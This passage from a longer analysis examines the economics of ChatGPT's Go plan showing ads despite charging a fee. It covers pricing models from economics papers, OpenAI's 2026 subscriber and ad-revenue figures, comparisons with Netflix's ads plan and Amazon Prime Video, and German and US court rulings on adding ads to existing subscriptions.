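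Free and Go moved closer together during 2026, whereas in this model the two most expensive plans merge first, and only after both carry a full load of ads. A simpler explanation is that everyday chat, which both plans now offer without limit, became cheaper to provide, though OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm this.

### Models of people who dislike ads

In other models, a plan like Go is less clearly worth selling. In *Optimal Price/Advertising Menus for Two-Sided Media Platforms*, DeValve and Pekeč (2022) study customers who differ in how much they dislike ads, which the company cannot observe. The company's best menu then tends towards a choice between free use with ads and paid use without them. It has little reason to both charge a customer and show them ads, since people who don't mind ads can use the free plan and people who do can pay to avoid them.

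*Hit the GAS* (Gutt, Mehta and Quinn, 2026) allows any combination of fee and ad load. As in the model by Ji and colleagues, one trait determines both how much a person values the service and how much ads bother them. Plans differ only in price and ads. The best menu is a sliding scale, on which people with a moderate interest in the content pay a reduced fee and see fewer ads.

Gutt and colleagues also estimated how much the sliding scale is worth, using a survey about an imaginary video streaming service. The 316 participants said what they would pay and how long they would watch with zero to four ads an hour. The researchers used the answers to calculate the most profitable version of each type of menu.

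| Menu | Best terms | Extra revenue from the sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| Free with ads only | 2.64 ads an hour | 148% |
| Subscription only | $11.69 a month | 20% |
| Free with ads, or paid without | 3.79 ads an hour, or $12.39 a month | 1.8% |
| Sliding scale | From 4 ads an hour at no charge to $12.49 without ads | – |

Most of the gain comes from offering two plans instead of one. The intermediate plans together add only 1.8%, because few people fall between the extremes. The gain is larger when ads earn a lot relative to the annoyance they cause and many customers value the service highly.

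Based on these figures, a plan that only replaced some of the ads with a small fee would hardly be worth offering. If Go is profitable, it is more likely because it offers more service than Free. OpenAI also markets the plan by its higher limits. However, the estimate comes from people imagining a video service and may not apply to a chatbot.

*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) models a company that can vary both its content and its ads. For the case where ads that earn more are also more annoying, the paper finds three kinds of menu.

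- If ads cause little annoyance for the money they earn, every plan has them, and people pay only for more content. Ichihashi and colleagues give the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* as examples.
- If ads are annoying but very lucrative, everyone gets all the content and some people pay to remove the ads, as on YouTube.
- If ads are annoying and less lucrative, the cheapest plan has limited content and ads, the middle plan has all the content with ads, and the top plan has all the content without them. Their examples are Netflix, Spotify and Peacock.

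The last of these menus looks most like ChatGPT's. In that menu, the middle and top plans have the same content, so the whole difference in price is a charge for removing ads, but upgrading from Go to Plus also buys better service. The model by Ji and colleagues, in which quality rises as ads fall, matches ChatGPT better in this respect.

Ichihashi and colleagues also find that a company may want its ads to be annoying. If two ads earn the same, the company prefers to show the more irritating one to the people who value the service least and the less irritating one to those who value it more. This discourages people who value the service more from choosing the same plan as those who value it least. OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue, which would rule out choosing ads for this purpose, and nothing in its documents suggests that it chooses them this way. But any company that charges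 people to avoid its ads has this incentive.

In the models by Ji, Gutt and Ichihashi and their colleagues, the people who most dislike ads are always the ones who most want the best service, because one trait determines both tastes. The models therefore leave out people who hate ads but need only a modest chatbot. Those people are the obvious customers for an ad-free Go, so the models cannot show how much money OpenAI gives up by not selling one. Gutt and colleagues also consider people who differ in both tastes, but they can only approximate the best menu of plans. *Screening with Advertisements* (2026) also treats the two tastes separately and studies how the best menu changes with the amount that advertisers pay.

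### How well the theory fits Go

OpenAI's plans broadly resemble those in the theory. The more expensive plans are better, the cheap ones show ads, and customers choose for themselves. There is some evidence that ChatGPT users sort themselves roughly this way. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports that free users leaned towards a version with ads and paying users towards a subscription.

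Ji and colleagues cite the launch of Go as an example of a company choosing service and ads together, but say that it does not establish their predictions about quality. They assume a monopoly and choose their numbers to show how the model works, without estimating them from ChatGPT or any other service. The fee of 0.03 shows that a fee and ads can coexist, but it can't be used to judge whether $8 is the right price. Ichihashi and colleagues add that other theories, including ordinary versioning and differences in how well people understand online advertising, can produce each of the menus they describe.

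ChatGPT's Ads-Free setting doesn't fit the model by Ji and colleagues. It gives Free users a useful service without a fee or ads, which no plan in either version of the model does. OpenAI may offer the setting to keep the trust of people who object strongly to ads, a motive the model leaves out.

Go's lack of the same setting is easier to explain. An ad-free plan with Go's allowances would tempt some Plus subscribers to downgrade, so OpenAI would have to price it high enough to deter them. The model supports keeping ads on Go if OpenAI fears such downgrades, but it doesn't predict how common they would be.

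Prices are a weak test of the model. According to the model, ads on cheaper plans let the company charge more for the ad-free ones, but Plus cost $20 in both January and October 2026. That doesn't refute the prediction, because Plus might have become cheaper if Go had stayed free of ads. In the example, ads also lower the fee for someone who would otherwise have bought a modest ad-free plan. Go's price in India did not fall when ads arrived, though better features may have made up for that.

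The gains in the model also depend on the comparison, since the people who benefit are those whom a subscription-only company would not serve. Someone in Delhi who had used Go without ads for a year and then began to see them at the same price is in a different position. The model is of little use for analyzing such a change, because Ji and colleagues assume that the company announces its menu once and sticks to it. They describe the case where the company can't commit to its menu as an open problem.

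In the model, an ad-free plan like Plus is worth selling only if ads do enough damage. With the values in the worked example, the ad-free plan would disappear if δ fell from 0.6 to below 0.35, because the company would then earn more from even the keenest users by showing them ads. Clearly labelled ads below the answer probably do less harm than ads mixed into it. If ads bother people less, fewer will pay to avoid them, and OpenAI could earn more by extending ads to Plus, despite its promise to keep that plan free of them.

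### Other explanations for a fee with ads

Menu pricing is only one possible reason for Go's terms. OpenAI's explanation is the cost of running the service, but a company can have reason to offer a plan with both a fee and ads even when its costs are low. Ichihashi and colleagues assume that serving another customer costs the company nothing, and their results still include such plans. In the worked example, the middle user's fee more than covers the cost of computing, but the plan still includes ads.

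Computing costs better explain how generous each plan is. Ji and colleagues find that cheaper computing leads the company to raise quality, reduce ads and offer ad-free service to more people. In the worked example, halving computing costs raises the share of users without ads from 15% to 22%. Ad revenue need not fall, because the remaining ads appear in better conversations and can earn more. In a variant where each improvement in quality adds less to the value of ads than the last, the same halving raises total ad revenue by 3.6%. If OpenAI's costs per chat have fallen, it has a reason, under this model, to show fewer ads on Go, but not necessarily to remove them.

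Competition is a good explanation for the low fee. Gutt and colleagues model a rival as an alternative that customers can choose. The rival forces the company to lower its fees. As the alternative improves, the company loses its least interested customers first and may end up showing fewer ads. Ji and colleagues model competition more roughly, by having the company give some weight to its users' benefit as well as its own profit. The four groups stay in the same order. When the weights are equal, the share of users without ads in the worked example doubles to 31%.

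Competition on its own would tend to produce a cheaper plan with fewer ads, so it can't easily explain why OpenAI added ads to a plan that had none. It does help explain the free year in India and the discount for some subscribers there who tried to leave. A company that only wanted to sort customers by what they would pay would have little reason to offer either. DeValve and Pekeč find that competition can make a menu of plans more valuable compared with a single price, and that it usually lowers prices most for people who strongly dislike ads.

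A low fee can also build an audience to sell to advertisers. *Content vs. Advertising*, by Godes, Ofek and Sarvary, describes media companies that underprice their content for this reason. It finds that competition can weaken the motive, because each extra reader or viewer becomes harder to turn into advertising revenue, and content prices may then rise. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), models an AI service that should show an ad only when the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which helps to keep users and turn them into subscribers. OpenAI sold Go without ads at first in many countries and added them later, which fits both ideas. That sequence would also fit a company that hadn't decided what to do about ads when it launched the plan.

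People who pay for ChatGPT may also be worth more to advertisers than people who don't, because a subscription suggests that someone has money to spend and uses the service seriously. Ji and colleagues model this by letting the value of ads rise with θ. In the worked example, if ads shown to the keenest users earn 0.2 more per unit of quality and ad load, the full ad load extends up to θ = 0.8, and only the top 4% of users have no ads. If this premium is 0.25 or more, the ad-free plan disappears.

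If advertisers pay more to reach Go subscribers than Free users, that would be a direct reason to keep ads on a paid plan, and it may be the reason that should worry Plus subscribers most. OpenAI's documents for advertisers don't give separate prices for the two groups. Ji and colleagues suggest tracking allowances, prices, ad exposure and movements between plans together to detect menu pricing. Outsiders can follow ChatGPT's prices and most of its allowances, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many ads each plan shows or how many people switch plans.

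## What the forecasts, subscriber counts and ad revenue show

At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected Go to replace Plus as its main consumer plan within the year. It forecast that Go subscribers would increase about 36-fold and Plus subscribers would fall by 80%. The technology news site The Information published the internal forecast on 28 April.

| Plan | Subscribers in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Change |
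|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 million | 112 million | 109 million more |
| Plus | 44 million | 9 million | 35 million fewer |
| Pro | About 0.5 million | About 1 million | Doubles |
| All three | About 48 million | 122 million | About 74 million more |

The 2025 figures for Go and Plus come from *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* by the technology writer Ed Zitron, who attributes them to the same report. The Pro figures are estimates. The Information reported only that Pro would double and stay below 1% of the total, but subtracting Go and Plus from the forecast total of 122 million leaves about a million. Some reports wrongly gave 122 million as the forecast for Go alone.

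According to The Information, OpenAI expected tens of millions of paying subscribers to downgrade. If the 35 million subscribers that Plus was forecast to lose all moved to Go, they would make up about a third of Go's forecast growth, and the other 74 million new Go subscribers would have to come from the Free plan or from outside ChatGPT. But the forecast gives only net changes, and some people would presumably leave Plus without taking Go, while others would join Plus for the first time.

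In the economic models, ads on a cheap plan help keep people on the expensive one. But OpenAI forecast that four out of five Plus subscribers would leave that plan anyway, so protecting Plus was probably not its main reason for putting ads on Go. The Information reports that OpenAI hoped to earn more by showing ads to a larger number of users than by relying on Plus fees.

### Fees lost and fees gained

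The average price Go subscribers pay mostly determines whether OpenAI needs the ads to make up for lost Plus fees. Go costs $8 a month in the United States and, according to The Information, around $5 in countries such as India. The table applies each price to all 109 million new Go subscribers.

| Monthly fees | Everyone pays $5 | Everyone pays $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost from 35 million Plus subscribers | $700 million | $700 million |
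| Gained from 109 million Go subscribers | $545 million | $872 million |
| Net change | $155 million less | $172 million more |

OpenAI breaks even if the new subscribers pay an average of $6.42 a month, which would happen if just under half of them paid $8 and the rest paid $5. That mix would be hard to reach for a plan that OpenAI launched first in India and Indonesia. If all the new subscribers paid the Indian price of about $4.40, OpenAI would fall short by about $220 million a month.

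At $5, ads would have to bring in about $1.40 a month from each Go subscriber to close the gap. But many of those subscribers would come from the Free plan, where OpenAI could have shown them ads anyway. If all the new Go subscribers came from either Plus or Free, and people saw as many ads on Go as on Free, only the 35 million from Plus would add to OpenAI's ad revenue. Ads would then have to bring in about $4.40 a month from each of them.

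These figures cover only fees, before taxes and app-store commissions, and leave out Pro. Half a million more Pro subscribers at $200 would add $100 million a month, almost two thirds of the shortfall at $5. That estimate is rough because the half million comes from subtracting rounded numbers.

The cost of running the service is a bigger omission. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's company-wide inference costs (the computing needed to answer users) at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026. Zitron expected 109 million more subscribers to increase OpenAI's losses greatly. That is likely if most of them are new to ChatGPT or move up from Free and use Go's larger allowances. People who move down from Plus probably cost less than before, because they lose access to its stronger model. If each new Go subscriber added an average of one dollar a month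 to OpenAI's costs, the total increase would be $109 million a month.

### Zitron's criticism

Zitron, whose newsletter is highly critical of OpenAI's finances, made the $5 calculation himself. He pointed out that OpenAI would be $155 million short even if it succeeded in what he called the largest user acquisition campaign in history. He expected the company to answer that it would show these subscribers ads and that some of them would pay $8. He wrote that neither answer was "substantive".

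Either could close the gap in theory, so he dismissed them too quickly. He had better reason to doubt that Go could add 109 million subscribers in a year, because by his account it had only 3 million in 2025, after several months on sale in Asia.

He also questioned the claim that Plus would shrink "as a result" of Go's growth, and suggested that Plus might already have been losing subscribers for other reasons. He found the timing of the leak suspicious because the Wall Street Journal had just published bad news about OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal found that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that it was still struggling to keep subscribers.

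But OpenAI made the forecast at the start of the year, before most of the missed sales targets, so it can't have been a response to them. In late February the company said that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. That statement combined all consumer plans. Plus could still have been shrinking while Go grew, so Zitron's suspicion is possible but unproven.

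OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Zitron, but it called the Wall Street Journal's report "prime clickbait". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Disputes Growth Worries Amid Subscription Changes* also quotes the company as saying it was "firing on all cylinders", with demand growing among business customers and for its new advertising operation. None of these remarks is about Plus subscribers moving to Go.

### More than 100 million paying subscribers

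OpenAI has published several subscriber counts since then, but none separates Go from Plus. The newest, from a press briefing on 2 December 2026, is more than 100 million paying ChatGPT subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, cites Business Insider's report of the briefing and notes that the total includes business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, gives the same total.

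| Date | Weekly users | Paying subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 700 million | About 35 million on Plus and Pro |
| Late February 2026 | More than 900 million | More than 50 million consumers, plus more than 9 million business users |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | No new figure |
| 2 December 2026 | 1.2 billion | More than 100 million, consumers and business users together |

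The 2025 row comes from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030*, which put paying users at roughly 5% of weekly users. Search Engine Land reported the February business figure.

The December total is roughly 70% higher than February's, counting business users in both months. Including them brings the February number to about 59 million; leaving them out of that month makes the total appear to have doubled. Growth was still fast for nine months, and it happened while OpenAI was extending ads from one country to 89. Business plans and Plus could account for much of the increase, so it does not rule out an effect of ads on Go sales.

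OpenAI forecast 122 million subscribers for its consumer plans alone, while the "more than 100 million" it announced includes business users. If the number of business users had stayed at 9 million, about 91 million of the 100 million would be consumers, a quarter fewer than forecast. The number of business users has probably risen, which would make the shortfall larger. The total could be somewhat above 100 million, but OpenAI would most likely have announced a higher figure if it had 122 million consumer subscribers. Go has almost certainly missed its target of 112 million, since its subscribers are only part of the consumer total.

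How badly this affects OpenAI depends on how subscribers split between Go and Plus. If there are 90 million consumer subscribers, ignoring Pro, and Go costs $5, two possible splits give very different incomes.

| Case | Plus | Go | Monthly fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 million | 3 million | $895 million |
| Plus keeps all its subscribers | 44 million | 46 million | $1,110 million |
| Plus shrinks as OpenAI forecast | 9 million | 81 million | $585 million |

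In the last case, OpenAI would have almost twice as many consumer subscribers as in 2025 but earn about a third less from them. Its fee income would match the 2025 level only if Plus kept roughly 30 million subscribers. If every Go subscriber paid $8, the last case would bring in $828 million, much closer to the 2025 level. The headline count of 100 million fits any of these outcomes.

OpenAI has not published how many people have moved from Plus to Go, how many have cancelled either plan, or whether cancellations rose when ads arrived in a country. The Wall Street Journal's remark about subscribers leaving came before most countries had ads and was not specifically about Go. Cancellation data from India would be useful, because ads began there in late August and the first free years of Go ended in early November. Some Indians whose plans renewed at 399 rupees may have started to count as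 paying subscribers just before the December briefing, but OpenAI has not said how many stayed.

Paying subscribers now make up about 8.3% of weekly users. OpenAI had earlier forecast 8.5% for 2030, according to Reuters, so by this measure it is almost four years ahead. But a subscriber paying $5 is worth much less than one paying $20, and the earlier forecast may not have included business users.

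Weekly user numbers matter for advertising because most users are on the Free plan. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced a billion active users at the end of July, seven months after its original target date. By 29 September it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). OpenAI gave the same rounded figure in December, so growth may have slowed that autumn.

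### What the ads have earned

OpenAI expected $2.4 billion in ad revenue in 2026, according to a second report by The Information. The company has since published only run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year. On 31 August, OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion. In early December, Sarah Friar said it had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

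| Date | Annualised run rate | Equivalent per month | Per weekly user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | $1 billion | $83 million | 8 cents |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | $167 million | 14 cents |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $250 million | 21 cents |

Ads will bring in little more than half of the $2.4 billion forecast for 2026 at best, even though the $3 billion annual rate is higher than the forecast. If revenue rose steadily from nothing on 9 February to the August rate and then to the rate before the holidays, and December matches the Cyber Monday pace, the total for 2026 comes to about $0.9 billion. The total is still only $1.3 billion under the much more generous assumption that OpenAI earned the August rate from the first day and the pre-holiday rate from the start of September. Both estimates are probably too high for December, since advertisers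 spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday.

For Go, it is more useful to compare ad revenue with the $155 million a month in fees that OpenAI would lose if its subscriber forecast came true at $5. In August, ads on all plans in all countries earned about half that amount. By the start of the holiday season they earned slightly more than $155 million a month, but this included ads on the Free plan, which OpenAI could show even if Go had none.

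OpenAI has not published ad revenue per user for either plan. The per-person averages in the table cover everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week, including Plus subscribers, minors and people in countries without ads, so the average for people who do see ads must be higher. But even at the Cyber Monday pace, ad revenue would average $1.40 a month per person only if it all came from fewer than 180 million people, and ChatGPT's ad audience is probably several times as large.

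Go subscribers may be worth more to advertisers than that average. Ads probably also earn more in rich countries, but the $8 fee already more than breaks even there. OpenAI most needs ads to fill the gap in places like India, where advertisers usually pay less. On the available figures, ads on Go probably don't yet make up for the revenue lost when a Plus subscriber moves to Go, though they may add usefully to the fee from someone who would otherwise have stayed on Free.

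Further growth depends on whether the ads work for advertisers. OpenAI says that tens of thousands of businesses use them, and cites an online shop that made three times as much in sales from the ads as it spent on them over 28 days. OpenAI chose this example, so it is likely to be a favorable one. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that several days before the August announcement, advertising agencies had been discussing on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results. Neither account measures how the ads perform overall. Some of the early revenue may also have come from businesses that were trying out a new format and may not keep buying.

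### How much OpenAI depends on ads

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income. The company took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra. Friar put the latest quarter at $10 billion, according to *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. If the fourth quarter continues at the recent annualised rate of about $50 billion, revenue for the year will be close to $35 billion, which EconoTimes reports is also OpenAI's current projection. On the estimate above, ads would supply less than 3% of that revenue.

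That would beat the $30 billion in total revenue that OpenAI was forecasting in April, according to PYMNTS, even though ads and consumer subscriptions both appear to have fallen short. Business customers are the likely reason. Sacra estimates that they provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and the company said that its annualised revenue from them doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI was counting heavily on consumers when it planned Go, but its growth in 2026 has come largely from other sources.

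OpenAI's total annualized revenue figure is less reliable than it looks. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure in October from about $70 billion to $50 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it was still around $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the number. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its other products. An extra $1 billion from ads would barely change the total, so the flat figure is little evidence of whether ads are working.

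OpenAI's costs are far larger than its ad revenue. Forlini cites a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. A full year of ad revenue at the Cyber Monday pace would cover a fifteenth of that. Ads probably help to fund Free and Go, as OpenAI says, but they bring in too little to be what keeps the two plans running.

OpenAI has forecast $11 billion in ad revenue for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030, when ads would make up more than a third of its total revenue. The 2027 figure requires an average of over $900 million a month, almost four times the Cyber Monday pace. Martin Peers, who reported these numbers for The Information, doubted that anyone could take forecasts as far ahead as 2030 seriously and advised OpenAI to stop giving them to investors. Although the forecasts are weak evidence of what ads will earn, they are good evidence of what OpenAI is planning for.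 If OpenAI believes them, it has a reason to show ads to Go subscribers now, even if those ads earn little so far, because introducing ads would be harder after years without them.

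## How other paid services with ads compare

Video streaming services showed ads to people paying a monthly fee before OpenAI did, and two of the largest introduced them in different ways. In 2022 Netflix launched a cheaper plan with ads, which existing members did not have to switch to. In 2024 Amazon put ads on Prime Video, a service its customers were already paying for, and charged extra to remove them. In the United States, Go resembles the Netflix plan, but in India and Indonesia, where people had used Go for about a year without ads, it is closer to Prime Video.

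### Netflix's cheaper plan

Netflix charges $8.99 a month for its ads plan in the United States, about a dollar more than Go. According to Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the plan made up more than 60% of sign-ups in the first quarter of 2026 in the countries that have it. Most new customers there evidently accept ads for a lower price. The share of all members who see ads is probably smaller, because many people joined before the plan existed. OpenAI forecast a much higher share for Go, 92% of its consumer subscribers in 2026.

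Netflix's ad revenue is growing quickly, though more slowly than the company expected. Netflix earned over $1.5 billion from ads in 2025 and forecast about $3 billion for 2026, according to its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). In the second quarter, ad revenue rose by about 80% to $618 million, but this was 7.2% below analysts' expectations, according to Ansari and Savla's S&P Global analysis, *Netflix postQ* (2026). In October, Netflix cut its 2026 forecast to about $2.7 billion because some of its advertising products were delayed, according to Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026).

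| Netflix, all plans | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | Over $1.5 billion | About $2.7 billion |
| Total revenue | $45.2 billion | About $51.1 billion |
| Ads as a share of revenue | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Total revenue per paid membership per month | $11.60 | $13.10 |
| Ad revenue per paid membership per month | 38 cents | 69 cents |

The figures per membership are rough. Each is a year's revenue divided by the 325 million paid memberships Netflix had at the end of 2025, so the 2026 figures are a little too high if membership has grown. The 325 million also includes members who see no ads. In 2026, ads would bring in about $2.10 a month from each member on the ads plan if a third of members were on it, or about $1.15 if 60% were.

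Netflix's ads might therefore earn $1.40 a month per subscriber, which is what OpenAI would need from each new Go subscriber at a $5 fee to make up for lost Plus fees. They almost certainly don't earn the $4.40 OpenAI would need if only former Plus subscribers added to its ad revenue, even though Netflix has been selling ads for about three years longer.

OpenAI has built up its ad sales much faster than Netflix. After Cyber Monday, its ad sales were running at $250 million a month, already above the $225 million a month that Netflix expects to average in 2026. But OpenAI's figure comes from a busy shopping period and a much larger audience. OpenAI has also taken ads to new countries faster. Netflix had planned to bring ads to 15 more countries but has postponed this until 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Netflix Q3 2026* (2026).

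Ads still provide only about a twentieth of Netflix's revenue. The ads plan may be worth more to Netflix as a form of menu pricing, a way to sell cheap subscriptions without cutting the price of the ad-free plans. OpenAI forecasts that ads will supply more than a third of its revenue by 2030, a far larger share than Netflix has achieved. That is more plausible for OpenAI because it can also show ads to hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Still, investors had hoped for more from Netflix too. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) reports that Ross Benes, an analyst at Emarketer, called the lower forecast "concerning" for a company under pressure to find income beyond subscriptions.

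There is no sign that the ads plan has driven Netflix members away. Netflix raised prices in the United States, Mexico and Spain in the first half of 2026, and its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says the effect was consistent with earlier price changes. A smaller share of members cancelled in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026). Both statements cover all plans together. A cheap plan can reduce cancellations by letting people downgrade instead, but Netflix does not report in these letters how many members have moved from an ad-free plan to the ads plan. That number would be the best available guide to how many Plus subscribers might move to Go.

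### Amazon's charge for removing ads

Amazon began showing ads on Prime Video by default in early 2024. Members who wanted to avoid them had to pay another $2.99 a month in the United States or €2.99 in Germany. Americans could also buy Prime Video on its own for $8.99 with ads or $11.98 without, a third more, according to a 2025 report by Asianet Newsable.

The most detailed account of the change to Prime Video comes from a German judgment, BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026). On 3 January 2024 Amazon emailed its German members to say that "limited" advertising would start on 5 February, that their fee would stay the same and that they did not need to do anything. Prime Video had already carried some advertising, such as trailers and half-time commercials in football matches, but had not interrupted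 films and series with it. Members who did not pay the €2.99 to avoid the ads also lost Dolby Vision picture and Dolby Atmos sound.

Amazon gave advertisers a large audience at once by showing ads to Prime members unless they opted out. It had about 17 million Prime members in Germany in 2019. Netflix had to persuade people to choose its plan with ads. OpenAI had less need for Amazon's approach because it could already reach a huge audience on the Free plan.

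Prime cancellations would be a poor measure of how much people minded the ads. In Germany, members pay €8.99 a month for a bundle that includes free delivery, music and photo storage, and they cannot buy the video service separately. Anyone who cancelled over the ads would lose the free delivery too. A Go subscriber who cancels loses only Go's extra allowances and can still use the Free plan, so OpenAI is probably more likely to lose subscribers over ads than Amazon was.

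### What the courts decided

Prime members sued in both the United States and Germany, and the courts have disagreed.

| Court | Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US District Court, Seattle | July 2025 | Dismissed subscribers' suit permanently | Subscribers appealed |
| Munich Regional Court I | December 2025 | Ruled against Amazon | Amazon appealed |
| Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) | July 2026 | Dismissed class action | Consumer group announced an appeal |

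The American case began in February 2024, when Wilbert Napoleon, a Prime member in California, sued Amazon over the ads. Judge Barbara Rothstein dismissed the first version of the complaint in early 2025. She wrote that nobody disputed that Amazon "never promised" an ad-free service, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Defeats Claims Over Ads In Prime Video*. She later dismissed a revised complaint, treating the ads as a "benefit modification" that the membership agreement allowed, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Prime Subscriber Suit Against Amazon Over Ads*. ConsumerAffairs' *Judge tosses lawsuit over ads on Prime Video* explained that Amazon's terms let it add or remove Prime benefits at its sole discretion. The subscribers then took the case to a federal appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Subscribers Want Appeals Court To Revive Claims Over Streaming Ads*.

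In Germany, the national federation of consumer organisations won the first ruling, on 16 December 2025. The Munich court held that Amazon needed customers' consent to introduce ads, because they could assume when they signed up that Prime Video would be ad-free, and this was an essential part of what they were paying for. According to *Introduction of advertising on Amazon Prime inadmissible without customer consent* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026), the court found Amazon's email misleading because it implied that no consent was necessary. The court ordered Amazon to send corrections to the affected customers. Under the judgment (Landgericht München I, 2025), Amazon also faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it sends a similar message.

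Seven months later, the Bavarian Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about the same email. The consumer centre in Saxony had brought a class action for damages, which almost 324,000 people joined, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gescheiterte Sammelklage*. It wanted Amazon to refund the €2.99 charges to people who had paid them, and at least half the membership fee to those who had put up with the ads. The judges found that the contract did not promise a service without ads. They noted that Amazon's terms promised the same members ad-free music, but not ad-free video. They also rejected the argument that years without commercial breaks had given members a right to keep watching without them, because that reasoning would turn any long-standing company practice into a duty.

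The Bavarian judgment is more carefully argued on the contract's wording, but the Munich court's view is closer to how most people buy a subscription. They see what the service is like and assume it will stay that way. Both decisions are under challenge, so German law on the question remains unsettled.

In a later ruling, on 1 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court struck down an increase in the Prime fee that Amazon had made without members' explicit consent, according to ntv's *BGH kippt Preiserhöhung bei Amazon-Prime* (2026). The case was about the fee, not the ads. But if the ruling makes it harder for companies in Germany to raise the price of existing subscriptions, they may prefer to add advertising instead, as long as the Bavarian decision stands.

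### Where Go fits

| | Netflix ads plan | Prime Video | ChatGPT Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| How ads arrived | With a new plan | On an existing service | Soon after launch in the US; about a year later in India |
| US monthly price with ads | $8.99 | $8.99 if bought alone (2025) | $8 |
| Way to avoid ads | More expensive plan | Pay $2.99 more | Pay $12 more for Plus, or use Free with lower limits |

Like people who choose Netflix's ads plan, American subscribers to Go could know about the ads when they signed up, because OpenAI announced them on the day it began selling Go in the United States. But Netflix gives its American customers a discount for accepting ads, while ChatGPT shows ads to free users as well, so a Go subscriber pays $8 a month for larger allowances and still sees ads. Netflix's sign-up figures show that people will accept ads to save money, but not that they will pay more for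 a service that still has ads.

OpenAI treated its early Go subscribers in India and Indonesia more like Amazon treated Prime members. They signed up for a service without ads, and OpenAI later added ads at the same fee. Amazon let its members avoid the ads for a small extra charge, but OpenAI gave Go subscribers no such option, which made their deal worse. They were better off in having committed less money, since they could leave after a month, while some German Prime members had paid up to €89.90 for a year in advance when the ads arrived. Many subscribers in India were on a free year and had paid nothing.

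European subscribers fall in between, because those who joined in the months before ads reached them could have read OpenAI's January announcement of the American test. Under the Bavarian court's approach, a German subscriber who sued would need to show that OpenAI's terms or marketing promised no ads. The Munich court would focus more on what the subscriber could reasonably expect when signing up, and the January announcement would help OpenAI on that point but not settle it.

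### Why a chatbot is different

Netflix spends most of its money making or licensing programmes. Once it has paid for a series, showing it to one more person costs very little, and each extra hour of viewing creates room for more ads. OpenAI, by contrast, has to pay for computing every time ChatGPT answers. A heavy viewer on Netflix's ads plan is therefore likely to be profitable, while a heavy user of Go could cost more than the fee and the ads bring in. Netflix also expects to keep 31.5% of its 2026 revenue as operating profit, whereas OpenAI still spends more cash than it takes in. The success of Netflix's plan is good evidence that customers will accept ads on a service they pay for, though it is only weak evidence that OpenAI can make money this way.

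The price of avoiding ads is also harder to interpret on ChatGPT. Amazon's $2.99 fee mostly just removes ads, though in Germany it also restores the better picture and sound. Upgrading from Go to Plus costs four times as much as Amazon's fee and also brings a stronger model, so the number of people who upgrade is a poor measure of how many dislike the ads.

Amazon's price suggests why OpenAI might not want to sell an ad-free Go. If OpenAI also charged $2.99 to remove ads, the plan would cost $10.99 a month, and OpenAI would lose $9.01 a month in fees from each Plus subscriber who switched to it. To make up for each one, OpenAI would need just over three Go subscribers to pay the extra $2.99, and slightly more to replace the lost ad revenue. It would save some computing, though, because the people who left Plus would give up the stronger model. Amazon didn't have this problem in 2024 because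 the ad-free version was the best Prime Video it sold.

The difference between Go and Plus was smaller when Go first launched, because subscribers to both plans had the same model, according to Android Authority's *Buyer beware*. Video services can also keep their best picture quality for more expensive plans, but lower picture quality does not change the film, whereas a weaker model may give a worse answer.

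Netflix and Amazon interrupt programmes with ads, and viewers have to wait for them to finish. An ad below a ChatGPT answer is probably less annoying because it doesn't delay the user.

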